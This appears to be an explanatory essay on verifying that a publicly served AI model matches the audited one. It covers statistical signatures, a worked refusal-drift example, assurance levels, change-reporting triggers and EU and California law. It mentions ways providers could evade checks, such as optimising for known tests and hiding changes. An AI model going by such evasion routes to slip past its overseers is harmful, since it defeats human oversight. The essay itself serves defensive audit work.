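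The response to a mismatch depends on which layer of the deployed system changed. A new classifier means that refusals and ways around the safeguards need new tests, but it doesn't change what the model can do with its safeguards off. New weights put every earlier finding in doubt, including those that outsiders can't retest.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tested a release candidate in June. With safeguards off, the model could not carry out a serious cyberattack alone. With safeguards on, it refused 480 of 500 harmful requests, or 96%. Before the launch, the evaluator decided that a fall of two percentage points in the refusal rate would matter, as would a three-point change on 1,000 harmless questions about finding bugs.

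Suppose the weekly MMD test on the text of answers raises an alarm on 3 August and again the next morning. The open-weight control shows no change, and neither does another snapshot from the same provider. The test also raises an alarm when run from a second account in another country. The evaluator can now be fairly confident that something about this model's service has changed, and that the change isn't limited to one account.

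The next tests give these results:

| Test | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ from the stored ones, on 300 obscure facts | 6 in a repeat run | 6 |
| Correct answers to 1,000 bug-finding questions | 700 | 704 |
| Requests blocked by the classifier, of 500 | 150 | 150 |
| Requests the model itself refused, of 500 | 330 | 305 |

The questions about obscure facts give no sign of a different model. On the bug-finding questions, 100 results changed, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to +2.0 points, inside the three-point margin. But refusals fell from 480 to 455, or from 96% to 91%. The model now answers 35 requests it used to refuse and refuses 10 it used to answer. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 4,000 times. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 2.4 to 7.6 points, entirely above the two-point limit.

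The classifier blocked as many requests as before, so the likely cause is a new system prompt or further training. The API also counts 64 more input tokens per request than it did in June, which suggests that the system prompt changed. A week later, the provider confirms that on 1 August it added an instruction to reduce unnecessary refusals, and says the weights are the same.

The evaluator should withdraw the refusal finding for the period from 1 August and publish the new figure of 91%. It should also repeat its tests of how easily users can get around the safeguards, because the new instruction may have made this easier. The finding about cyberattacks can stand for now, since the results on facts and bugs are consistent with the provider's explanation. It would be worth asking for a few hours with the safeguards-off version to confirm this.

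If the provider hadn't replied, the evaluator should have marked the cyberattack finding as unconfirmed after 3 August. Further training could have caused the fall in refusals and might also have improved the model's hacking. The bug-finding result makes a large improvement less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The evaluator can now record new reference answers so that the same change doesn't trigger an alert every week. The evaluator still needs the June sample to detect gradual changes. If six updates each lowered the refusal rate by one point, comparing each version with the previous one would show a fall of only one point each time, while comparing the latest version with the June sample would show a fall of six.

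### What a match entitles an evaluator to write

According to Ristea and Mavroudis, a claim about a deployed model has two parts: that some configuration had a certain property when somebody tested it, and that people who use the model now are reaching that configuration. A behavioural match is only probabilistic evidence for the second part, so a careful evaluator reports the match separately from the original finding.

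In the example above, a successful check in July could have led to this statement:

> The public endpoint was tested from 6 to 12 July 2026 through two ordinary customer accounts in the United States and Germany, with text-only access and high reasoning effort. Its score on 1,000 bug-finding questions was within 3 percentage points of the score of the release candidate tested from 8 to 14 June (difference −0.2 points, 90% interval −1.8 to +1.4). Its refusal rate on 500 harmful requests was within 2 points of the release candidate's (difference −0.4 points, 90% interval −1.9 to +1.1).

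The evaluator should add the exact model identifiers to the statement and say that the margins were fixed in advance. If the original finding came from a version with its safeguards off, the evaluator should also say that the July check didn't include that version.

The July results don't show that the public model is the tested model, that its weights are the same, or that it is safe. They also don't cover August. Saying that the cyberattack finding probably still applies is a separate inference, and readers need to see the reasons for it: the bug-finding scores agree, the two June versions performed alike on ordinary tasks, and the provider has announced no new training.

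A mismatch calls for similar restraint. A tester can report the measurement, such as "The endpoint's refusal rate on harmful requests was 5 points lower than the release candidate's." Saying that the provider replaced the model is an accusation, which the August results in the example would not have supported.

A statement like this also needs an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The July statement could lapse when the provider announces a change, when a weekly check raises a confirmed alarm, or after three months at the latest. The time limit covers changes that the provider doesn't announce and the weekly check misses.

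### Where model signatures fit in the AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues place this kind of check at the second of the four levels mentioned earlier, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-2, called moderate assurance, auditors develop "statistical model signatures" to confirm that the audited models correspond to the deployed ones. The levels treat the problem differently:

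| Level | Ways to connect the audited and deployed models | What the audit still can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Mostly the company's own statements | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Statistical model signatures and some continuous monitoring | Sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Access to the weights and constant automated checks for changes | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
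| AAL-4, very high | Attestation by hardware, inspection of weights and deployment settings | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Auditors at AAL-2 still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, which fits the limits of behavioural tests described earlier.

Comparing two sets of answers isn't enough to reach AAL-2. An AAL-2 audit takes months and also includes staff interviews, access to internal safety documents and repeats of some of the company's own evaluations. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that it might cost $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1. Some of the text comparisons described earlier cost less than $100, so an AAL-1 audit could include the signatures without becoming much more expensive.

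This would help with a weakness in AAL-1 reports. Brundage and colleagues give a hypothetical AAL-1 conclusion in which an auditor worked for three weeks with API access and found no evidence that "the system" could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The conclusion includes the length of the test and the kind of access, but no version or date. Unless the report gives those details elsewhere, a reader six months later couldn't tell which system the auditor meant.

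### When should a change trigger a duty?

So far, the evaluator has had to discover the change. Providers could also have a duty to report it, and existing rules often rely on terms such as "material change" or "substantial modification". Abraham and Bucknall argue that these terms are rarely tied to clear thresholds for behaviour. They propose three triggers instead:

| Trigger | What sets it off | The provider's duty |
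|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score moves beyond a set threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the model fully again |
| Drift | Behavioural fingerprints move beyond a calibrated threshold across many prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool access, computing budget for answers or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

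In the worked example, the new instruction would have set off the component trigger on 1 August, whatever its effect. If the provider had disclosed the prompt, the evaluator would have had much less to investigate. The five-point fall in refusals might also have set off the capability trigger, and the provider would then have had to evaluate the model again. A new type of GPU is not among the listed components, but it could set off the drift trigger if the threshold were too low.

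Abraham and Bucknall leave open where the thresholds should be. They call numerical thresholds illustrative and say that choosing which behaviours matter is a value judgement. A low threshold would produce many reports about harmless changes, while a high one might miss the ten answers about nerve agents. Separate thresholds for the most dangerous categories would help, because a total can hide changes in them.

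Abraham and Bucknall also worry that providers would optimise for known tests. If they did, neither the capability trigger nor the drift trigger would go off. The component trigger would still apply because it doesn't depend on test results, but outsiders would have to trust the provider to report the change. The three triggers therefore work better together than any would alone, though a provider that optimised for the tests and hid its changes could avoid all three.

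Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist, because the triggers would raise their costs and reduce their freedom to make quick changes. That freedom has some value for safety, since a provider that discovers a new way around its safeguards should be able to adjust a classifier the same day. The component trigger allows this because it requires disclosure within a fixed period, not advance permission. Abraham and Bucknall note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting changes and retesting, but don't claim that AI carries the same risks.

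### What the law requires

The main European and Californian rules give regulators access to models or require companies to report changes, but they don't require a provider to prove that the model it serves is the one that was audited.

| Rule | What it provides | Does it require proof of a match? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access to models for the European Commission on request | No, but the Commission could check for itself |
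| EU Code of Practice | A new risk assessment before certain deliberate changes | No |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of substantial modifications | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Not unless the audit has to cover it |

The EU's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judwhether the provider complies with the AI Act, or to investigate systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page (text as of 27 July 2026). The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and a provider that refuses faces a fine. These enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

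Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access can go far beyond what a customer gets. It may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission could then compare the weights on production servers with those of the tested version. It can also make the provider switch off logging of its access, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This would help keep test questions secret, although the provider might still recognise the Commission's requests as they arrive. But Article 92 gives the Commission a power to investigate, and providers don't have to supply evidence of a match until the Commission asks for it.

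The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it give the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the versions on the market, provides the system prompt and explains why the risks are acceptable. They have to update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something such as further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer has materially undermined this explanation. If a deliberate change makes an update necessary, the company has to finish the update and a full risk assessment before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it normally also has to provide an updated report every six months.

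In the worked example, the provider would first have decided whether the new instruction materially undermined its safety case. If it decided that the instruction did not, an evaluator who measured the five-point fall would have good grounds to challenge that decision.

Under the Code, the Model Report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. Five answers are too few for a statistical test, but a larger set could make matching easier by serving as a reference sample that the company can't later alter.

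Signatories also commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. Evaluators get the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They could then repeat the dangerous-capability tests that ordinary customers can't run. The company may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Their results would still not prove a match, because they might receive a different version from the one behind the public endpoint.

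The Code comes closest to requiring evidence of identity in the "Model authenticity" field of its *Model Documentation Form*. There the company must provide evidence, but only "where available", such as a secure hash if it distributes the model's files or the endpoint's web address if it offers a service. A hash identifies the files, but an endpoint's address, like an alias, can later lead to a different model.

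California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. If a developer substantially modified a model and published no report, a behavioural mismatch could help to expose the change. But a developer that says it has made no substantial change doesn't have to prove this to outsiders.

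Audits under Illinois' SB 315 could close part of this gap starting in 2028, depending on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own safety plan would learn nothing about the public endpoint unless the plan covered it. To establish a match, the auditor would have to compare the tested weights and safeguards with those on production servers, and repeat the comparison after each important change.
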